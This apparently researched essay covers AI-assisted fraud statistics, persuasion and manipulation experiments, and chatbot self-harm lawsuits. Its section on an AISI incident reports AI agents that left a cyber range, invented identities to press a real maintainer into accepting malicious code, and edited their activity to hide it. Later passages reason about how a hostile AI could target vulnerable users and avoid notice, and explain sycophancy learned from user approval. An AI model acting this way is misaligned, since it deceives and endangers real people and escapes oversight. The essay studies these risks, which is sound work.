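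Most of the money lost to AI-related fraud, $632 million, went into fake investments, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Frauds like the one at Arup come under "business email compromise", in which someone poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to pay. Victims reported losing $3 billion this way, but as far as they knew, only about 1% of that, a little over $30 million, involved AI.

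The last qualification matters because the FBI applies the label only if the person complaining mentions AI, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Someone who lost her savings to a charming stranger can't know that he used ChatGPT to improve his English. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI says is largely the work of the Southeast Asian syndicates, cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025. If the other syndicates use AI as routinely as the insiders described, counting every fraud that involved AI could make the total many times larger than $893 million. But most of those frauds would have happened without AI, so that total would exaggerate its effect. The label could also be applied to frauds that didn't use AI, for instance if a victim mentions AI because the fake investment was in an AI company.

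The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that online crime cost $148 billion in 2025 and that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The group seems to have scaled up the official figures to allow for unreported crime, which gives no new information about AI's share.

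There is also little sign that AI has changed which age groups get robbed. AARP, which represents older Americans, reports that they suffered $352 million of the AI-related losses, or 39%. People over 60 suffered 37% of all the losses in the FBI's report.

### The maintainer who refused

In all of these cases, a person had decided to deceive someone. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes what they found. AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents had left the exercise and acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

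In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Anyone can propose changes to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve them. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept its change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent other people files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

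Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had told it to solve a hacking challenge, given it internet access and switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge. AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that the people were real, or how likely such behaviour is outside a test.

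One of the most capable models available spent up to three days on the project and could not fool a volunteer who read the code. AISI warns, though, that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and the Linux maintainers who complain of too many AI-written patches are less able to be vigilant. An agent can also easily try other projects. If only one maintainer in a hundred would give in, an agent that approached 300 projects would have about a 95% chance of getting its code into at least one.

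## How far AI can persuade and manipulate

Bostrom's social manipulation superpower would take much more than fooling Ana for a minute, because winning supporters means changing what people believe or want and making the change last. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post that Amadori and colleagues quote. AI has since beaten some very good human persuaders in experiments. How far these results support the ambitious human thesis, that AI could talk anyone into anything, depends partly on what kind of influence the experiments measured.

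### Four kinds of influence

Persuasion can be fair or unfair. Rational persuasion is fair because it gives people facts and reasons to weigh for themselves. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Coercion takes away a person's options, usually with a threat, without affecting her judgement.

Suppose a salesman wants Ana to move her savings into a fund. He uses rational persuasion if he shows her that its fees are lower than her bank's, and deception if he tells her that it can't lose money. He manipulates her if he makes her feel stupid for hesitating, and coerces her if he threatens to tell her employer about her debts unless she signs.

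*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. But researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### What makes influence manipulative

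The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most philosophical accounts of manipulation into three groups, each of which has trouble with some obvious cases.

Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Taken strictly, this definition excludes almost all manipulation, since even a guilt trip works only if the target thinks about it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. But this excludes nagging and peer pressure, which are obvious to the target. If every non-rational influence counts, then graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview are manipulation too.

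Others say manipulation is trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unjustified emotion or a misplaced focus of attention, as Iago does to Othello. This definition fits flattery and gaslighting well, but it is harder to apply to a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, because he isn't tricking them.

A third view treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from medical ethics, a doctor makes clear she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to keep the peace. This view accounts for a teenager's nagging but not for misdirection, which needn't involve any pressure. Most people who write about manipulative pressure accept that manipulation also takes other forms.

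Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain what the two have in common. Robert Noggle suggests that both work by inducing a mistake, since people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no strict definition is possible and that cases resemble the clear examples to varying degrees. Michael Klenk focuses on the manipulator, who influences people without regard for whether his method shows them good reasons. Klenk's idea is useful for thinking about AI because a program that sends whatever message works best would fit it even if nobody intended to mislead.

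### Three hard cases

A chatbot can mislead Ana by telling her only the advantages of the fund, even if everything it says is true. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can present true facts in a manipulative way. Whether a one-sided account is manipulative depends on what the listener expects. A defence lawyer gives only one side, but a jury that knows this is her job isn't manipulated. If Ana thinks the chatbot is a neutral adviser, she will assume it has mentioned any serious drawbacks, and its selection of facts will give her a false picture.

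Suppose the chatbot flatters Ana so that she will listen to its advice to pay off her credit card. The advice is good, and she is better off for taking it. Akbulut and colleagues would distinguish harm in the process, which they think manipulation always involves, from harm in the outcome, which is absent here. The case for calling the flattery manipulation is weak if it only got Ana to read the reasons and they convinced her, but much stronger if she paid off the card to live up to the compliment.

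Finally, the chatbot might give Ana sound reasons but conceal that its owner earns a commission when she invests. She can check each reason, so it is hard to say that anything bypassed her judgement. But if she had known about the commission, she would probably have checked more carefully. This suggests a rough test, which is whether the influence would still work if the target knew its aim and method. The test is imperfect, since nagging can work even when the target knows both, but an experiment could measure the result.

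### Early experiments

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that talking to a chatbot could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they followed up with participants two months later. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that this also worked when people thought the AI was human, so the effect doesn't depend on special trust in machines. In 2026, Costello and other colleagues reported that language models could also talk people into conspiracy beliefs, so their ability to persuade isn't limited to true claims.

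Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each person spent about ten minutes debating either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, education, politics and a few similar details. In comparisons between someone who debated GPT-4 with these details and someone who debated a human without them, the first was more persuaded 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. The margin of error runs from about 56% to 72%.

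People took this as evidence that personal details make AI more persuasive, and the original paper said so. But *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the details was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The study was probably too small to settle the question, and GPT-4's instructions limited it to a sentence or two at each stage, which put it at a disadvantage.

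### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger test, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them, for nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group did. This figure is the shift in the average rating, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

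The researchers varied almost every factor suspected of making AI persuasive. Personalization, a common worry, added less than half a point on average and never more than one. By contrast, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that ChatGPT could write effective messages for different personalities, though a tailored message can be effective without being much better than a good general one.

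Size mattered somewhat more. A model trained with ten times as much computation was about 1.6 points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size and differed in their later training, were 3.5 points apart.

The team also trained for persuasion directly. They used more than 56,000 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. The method is also very close to what Klenk describes, because it selected each reply for its effect, regardless of whether the reply gave a good reason.

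Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked better than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could (10.6 points against 8.3). Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Approaches that produced more checkable claims generally persuaded more people.

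They also tended to produce more false claims. Overall, 81% of the claims were mostly accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the combinations of model, prompt and training that the team estimated to be the most persuasive, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate, about twice the average. But the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. A model that produces as many claims as it can probably runs out of accurate ones.

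Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

### Debaters and canvassers

These experiments mainly compared models with each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with skilled human persuaders. The study, which first appeared in June and was supported by AISI, covers 18,978 text conversations in which participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

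The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies they expected to be able to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations.

| Persuader | Average shift in attitude (points) |
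|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

No individual human did better than the AI's average by more than chance would explain. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

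The second-last row of the table is the most informative. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The rules may also have slowed the humans, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. But chatbots do write this fast in ordinary use, so the advantage is real even if it has little to do with eloquence.

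In a separate experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to donate to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with a control group, people gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21 pence more after talking to the AI. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say. But the donors were giving away small sums they had just received, and the canvassers had to make their case by text.

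The team contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. Four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Why so many facts persuade people

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims predicted very closely how persuasive the conversations were. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well. The participants also couldn't tell when they were hearing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

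Hackenburg and colleagues give several possible reasons why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the claims on it. These explanations differ morally, but the data can't distinguish between them. If the claims are true, the first two look like ordinary rational persuasion done very quickly. The third exploits a weakness in the listener's judgement, which is much closer to manipulation.

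The slowed-down version of the AI held conversations with just as many turns, so the AI didn't win by keeping people talking for longer. However, these experiments didn't test what happens when someone talks to an AI about the same issue every day for a year.

### The case for a ceiling

An average shift of 13 points is impressive for a 14-minute conversation, but more than half of the people who began as opponents still didn't support the policy afterwards. The conversations were also about public policy, where most people have little at stake, so people may be harder to persuade about their children or their religion.

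Greater capability may not make AI much more persuasive. On the trend Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025, a hundred times more computation would add only about three points. Better training could add more. But in the 2026 experiments, which included several newer models, the effect was no larger than the 15.9 points the team had estimated a year earlier for the most persuasive combination. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the issues and control groups differed. According to some theories of communication, there are also hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded.

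Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get people's attention. The participants earned about £12 an hour to discuss politics, and most people won't do that unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is, so a mediocre message with a huge audience can have more influence than a very persuasive one that few people read.

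The AI also had no opponent. In an election, voters hear from both sides, and both may have equally good AI. The experiments don't show how much of the 13 points would remain if another model then argued the opposite for 14 minutes.

Trust could also limit how well AI persuades. The human persuaders were strangers, and the AI might not have beaten a friend or a family doctor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that people will become stubborn and dismiss what AI tells them, even when it is right. There is little sign of this so far. Labelling a message as AI-written hasn't made it less persuasive, and *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots could change people's minds even when people recognized them as AI.

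### The case against a ceiling

People who doubt that persuasion has a ceiling often compare us to children. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that a superintelligence might persuade us as an intelligent adult persuades a child to act against its own interests, perhaps with strategies very different from those we are prepared for. The analogy shows that a large gap in understanding can make someone easy to exploit. But adults also have authority over children and control what they eat and where they go, and greater intelligence doesn't always persuade a young child to cooperate.

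A better argument is that the experiments were short. Suppose one conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of any shift remains after a month, roughly as in the 2025 follow-up. If the person has such a conversation every month, and each works as well as the first, the total shift measured right after each conversation levels off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With weekly conversations, about 80% of the shift remains by the next one, and the total levels off at about 49 points, which would turn many firm opponents into supporters.

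The assumption that every conversation is equally persuasive is probably too generous. The AI would run out of new facts, and the listener's views would have less room to change. But an AI that someone talks to every day could earn the trust that the strangers in these experiments lacked. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things researchers still need to test, and the results may matter more than any further comparison with debaters.

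An AI could also learn from far more experience than any human persuader has. The team's 56,000 training conversations produced a modest improvement, but hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. To learn persuasion from those conversations, an AI would need data on whether they changed anyone's mind. The researchers could get this data by asking their participants. A company can easily see whether a customer bought something, but not whether she changed her view of immigration.

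Finally, a persuader may be able to choose its targets. Musulan and colleagues say that it is now relatively easy to identify the most susceptible social media users from their behaviour and profiles. A fraudster or an extremist group doesn't need to persuade everybody, so an average effect can badly understate what they could achieve. This is a good reason to worry, but it supports the claim that AI could talk *someone* into almost anything, which is weaker than the ambitious thesis. Choosing susceptible targets doesn't help an AI that needs to persuade one particular person, such as the dictator whom *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* imagines a rogue AI winning over. The same paper notes that some people are harder to persuade than others, so each attempt risks revealing part of the plan.

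### Superhuman argument or superhuman manipulation

The 2026 results are good evidence that AI can out-argue expert humans in text, but not that it is better than humans at manipulation, since its advantage disappeared when it had to write at human speed. To show superhuman manipulation, an experiment would have to find that the AI still won when the amount of information was held equal. It should also compare the AI with skilled manipulators, such as successful swindlers, rather than with debaters.

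Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. The model had a hidden goal of pushing people towards one option. Some participants talked to a version instructed to use specific manipulative tactics, while others talked to one with the same goal but instructions not to deceive. A control group read equally one-sided information cards. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative tactics more often didn't consistently make it more successful. A model may therefore use manipulative tactics and fail to persuade people, or persuade them for reasons unrelated to those tactics, so counting the tactics in a transcript isn't enough to measure its influence.

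A more direct approach would be to tell participants afterwards what the AI's goal was and how it had tried to achieve it. Most people who had changed their minds for good reasons should keep their new opinions, while those who had been manipulated should often want to take them back. To support the ambitious thesis, the AI would also have to succeed with nearly everyone, including people who had been warned and could talk to a friend first.

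Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers can't justify causing participants real harm, which limits what experiments can test. But researchers could use small amounts of money. If an AI regularly got people to take £1 when they could have had £5 for themselves, and the best human swindlers couldn't, that would be evidence of superhuman manipulation, because there is no honest argument that the smaller sum is worth more.

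## When a model leads people to harm themselves

Experiments can't ethically put people at risk of serious harm, so most of the evidence on self-harm comes from lawsuits in which families allege that a chatbot contributed to a death. The chatbots were commercial products, far short of a superintelligence.

### Four kinds of involvement

A model can urge a person to harm themselves or endorse a plan they already have. It can deepen a false belief or a dependence that makes self-harm more likely. It can also fail to intervene when someone is clearly in danger. One conversation may involve several of these, but each requires different evidence to establish.

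A transcript would show that a model urged someone to harm themselves if the model raised the idea or pressed the person when they hesitated. This can be hard to judge even with the full text. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, recounts his last exchange as his mother's complaint describes it. He asked what the character would say if he could "come home right now", and it replied that he should. He took his life moments later. The reply can sound like encouragement to die to someone who knows what happened, but neither message mentions death, and a program continuing a love story could have given the same reply to a boy on his way home from school.

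A model's endorsement of self-harm is easier to recognize. Zane Shamblin, who was 23, told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbot replied with an approving farewell. He already had a plan, so the question about causation is whether a different reply would have changed what he did. Even if he seemed to have made up his mind, it might have, because suicidal crises often pass and many people remain undecided until very late. A transcript that shows someone wavering still can't establish what he would have done after a better reply.

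Several suits allege that a chatbot deepened a delusion. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. His estate says that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His mother's estate sued separately, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his estate's case as a duplicate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge's reasoning that whether the model caused her death and whether it caused his are not necessarily the same question. To show causation, one would want to know whether the belief came before the chatbot, grew with use, and faded when the use stopped. Even that might not be enough, because someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and talk to a chatbot all night, so the illness could explain both the delusion and the heavy use.

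In the suit over Adam Raine's death in April 2025 at age 16, his family claims, among other things, that OpenAI failed to interrupt his conversations with ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a commentary by Orlins that takes the family's side, reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. To show that the alleged failure caused his death, the family would need evidence that stopping the conversations or alerting someone would have saved him. OpenAI says that ChatGPT pointed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. If so, that kind of interruption didn't work, and the family can argue that OpenAI should have done more, though OpenAI can cite the referrals as evidence that it tried.

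### Whether anyone intended it

The suits direct their claims about intention at the companies, and nothing in these cases suggests that a model had someone's death as a goal. In the petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependency by remembering intimate details, imitating human mannerisms, agreeing more with users and being constantly available. If that is true, OpenAI intended to keep its customers, and the harm was a side effect that it should have foreseen.

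Most of the legal claims, such as negligence and product liability, don't require intent to harm. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the first suits also allege a breach of California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That claim should be much harder to prove, because a program that agrees with nearly everything isn't singling out one idea to encourage.

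### What the courts have decided

So far, the courts have decided very little about causation. In May 2025, the Florida court allowed most of the suit by Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, to proceed. At that stage a judge has to take the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish that they are. The court held that the app is a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The company had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims, but the judge was "not prepared to hold" at that point that a language model's output is speech. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, since releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control.

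In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which had a licensing deal with the company, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in three other states (Associated Press, 2026). The filings didn't disclose the terms, and judges still had to approve them. If the settlement stands, these claims won't go before a jury.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide. They say ChatGPT encouraged him, gave him instructions and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might have noticed. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company says he broke its terms of service, told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11, and said that people close to him ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also says the complaint quotes his chats selectively, which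 outsiders can't check because the full logs are under seal.

Some of the evidence that gets the most attention is weak. The complaint says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but that count could include messages urging him to call a crisis line. The complaint also says that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day to a few hundred after OpenAI relaxed its rules on self-harm in February 2025. The increase fits the parents' account, but a worsening illness could also have led him to use the chatbot more.

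In February 2026, a California judge ordered courts to handle Raine and 11 other suits together. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is still whether ChatGPT is a product. The families say it is, while OpenAI calls it a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability. Florida filed its own suit in June, and eight state attorneys general followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these suits mainly accuse the company of claiming without good reason that its products were safe. The growing number of suits shows that lawyers think they can win, but it isn't independent evidence of harm. After the Garcia ruling, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early victories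 might offer "false hope".

The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, comes closest to a claim that a chatbot led someone who had not been at risk to suicide. His parents say he had no history of mental illness, and that ChatGPT steered him over three months from Stoic philosophy to nihilism. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to the family, police investigators named these conversations as a contributing factor. However, teenagers often hide suicidal thoughts from their families, and even if police found no other cause, there may have been one. The family also says that Mathias was the one who first asked about ending his life.

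### What 1.2 million people a week means

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

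These figures don't show what effect ChatGPT had on people. OpenAI could count the same 1.2 million whether ChatGPT talked half of them out of harming themselves or made every one of them worse. To learn its effect, we would need to know what would have happened to these people without the chatbot.

OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is compatible with ChatGPT's users being no more suicidal than anyone else. In the US government's *National Survey on Drug Use and Health* for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said that they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them was in danger for only one week, about 0.03% of adults would be in danger in any given week. If the danger lasted three months, the figure would be 0.35%. OpenAI's figure lies between these two estimates, but the comparison is rough because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and many people in danger would never tell a chatbot.

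The estimate is still useful because it shows how many people in crisis the chatbot's replies can affect. Even a small improvement or worsening in those replies reaches more people in crisis in a week than most health services see in a year.

### Trials and clinical studies

The best evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, those who used it had improved considerably more than those on a waiting list. But staff supervised the conversations and could step in, which nobody does for people talking to ChatGPT on their own. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, since people on it get no attention.

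There is weaker evidence that ordinary companion chatbots sometimes prevent suicide. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Like the families' claims in the lawsuits, these are people's own reports about what would have happened without the app, and we should treat them with the same caution.

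*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. Those who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

*Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* searched the psychiatric records of about 54,000 patients in Denmark and found 38 whose notes suggested that chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The true number could be much higher, because few clinicians ask about chatbots. Sewell's therapist didn't know that he used one and blamed social media, according to his mother's complaint. The true number could also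 be lower, because a note that a patient discussed his delusions with a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot made them worse.

### Why chatbots agree with people

The most common explanation for these harms is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It comes from a standard training method. People choose which of two answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the second model rates highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree, even though nobody asked it to.

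People tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants who got a flattering answer about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and more willing to use that model again. A company that trains on users' approval or tracks how many return therefore gets a signal that flattery works.

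In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become far too agreeable. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited this behavior. This is evidence that training a model on users' approval can make it too agreeable. The update can't explain Adam Raine's death, which happened two weeks before its release, but the earlier version could have had a milder form of the same fault.

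Long conversations probably make the problem worse, because the model's next reply depends on everything said so far, including its own earlier agreement. In an invented example, Ana comes to believe her neighbours are watching her, and each of the model's replies has a 20% chance of challenging this. The chance that ten replies pass without a challenge is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the chance of a challenge starts at 20% but halves after each agreeable reply, that figure rises to about 65%. Ana will probably also state her belief with more confidence each time. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

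A friend who heard the same story for the tenth time would be more likely to get worried or bored, and either reaction might help.

### Protections and the evidence for them

The simplest protection is for the chatbot to recognize a crisis, respond calmly, encourage the person to contact someone they trust, and direct them to a service such as 988, which people in the United States can call or text. *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025) tested three leading chatbots by asking each one 30 questions about suicide, 100 times per question. ChatGPT and Claude reliably declined to answer the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. The study used single questions, so it provides little evidence about how chatbots behave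 in long conversations.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave an acceptable reply in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77%. This is a real improvement if the tests are sound, but OpenAI designed and graded them itself. The tests also measure the quality of replies, not what people do afterwards.

Families also want chatbots to alert someone. The Habibs say that 23 days passed between their son's question about ending his life and his death, and that nobody warned them. False alarms make this difficult. A detector that caught 90% of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would raise about 1.1 million correct alarms a week and 8 million false ones. Sending the police every time would be a disaster, and people who feared this might stop confiding in anyone. Telling a parent, or having a trained person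 read the conversation first, seems much more defensible. Whether the law requires any warning is unsettled. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in suits over a mass shooting in Canada, argues that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about threats.

Age checks let companies treat children differently. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, and OpenAI has introduced parental controls and software that estimates a user's age. According to Thubron, OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s in 2025. Yet the Habibs allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with their 15-year-old son in March 2026, even though his age was known. If they are right, an age check does little to protect a child when the rule that depends on it fails. Age checks would also not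 protect adults, and three of the five people whose deaths led to the first coordinated suits were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48.

Two American states have had laws on companion chatbots in force for about a year. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements, but also requires reminding minors every three hours to take a break and lets people harmed by a violation sue. It's too early to tell whether either law has saved lives. The reminders that a chatbot isn't human seem the least promising part, since someone can know that and still depend on it. Sewell's journal, as quoted in the court order, said that he and "the bot" both got depressed when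 they were apart.

### From accidental harm to deliberate harm

If even some of the allegations are true, they support part of the human thesis, because they show that text alone can contribute to a death, even when the system writing it is not highly intelligent and has no wish to do harm. Chatbots also already have the access a hostile system would need. They hold private conversations with hundreds of millions of people, many of whom trust them and tell them when they are at their weakest. A hostile system that remembered these conversations could pick out the most vulnerable people. If one in a hundred of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate died as a result, 12,000 people would be dead. A system could cause a catastrophe of that size without being able to persuade everyone to do whatever it wanted.

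These cases are much weaker evidence for the ambitious thesis. Most of the people involved were already ill, isolated or very young, and the cases came to attention because something went terribly wrong. They don't show how a typical adult would respond to the same messages.

The mechanism is also different, because a sycophantic chatbot reinforces what the user already thinks or wants. To make a contented person want to die, a system would have to change what they want, against the influence of everything else in their life. Agreeing too much isn't evidence that a chatbot could do this, and in the persuasion experiments, even moving people's views on public policy by 13 points took a great many facts. If a court upheld his parents' account, Mathias Habib's case would be the best evidence so far that a chatbot can change what a user wants as well as reinforce it, but he was 15, and one case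 can't show how many others would have responded in the same way.

A deliberate campaign would also have to stay hidden. A few dozen suspected cases have already led to lawsuits, new laws and changes to the products, and a sudden rise in deaths among one chatbot's users would draw far more attention. A superintelligence might avoid notice by acting slowly or leaving no clear record, but then it would harm fewer people before someone could stop it.

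Researchers could test, without putting anyone at risk, whether a chatbot can lead people to new beliefs or only follows the ones they already lean towards. They could recruit healthy adults and have a chatbot talk to each of them every day for a month about a harmless belief, such as that house plants grow better with music. The chatbot would try to strengthen the view that some participants already leaned towards, and try to persuade the rest of the opposite of theirs. If it succeeded only with the first group, the harms in these lawsuits would provide little evidence of what a superintelligence could do to people who were not already at risk.

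## Which defences hold against a more intelligent attacker

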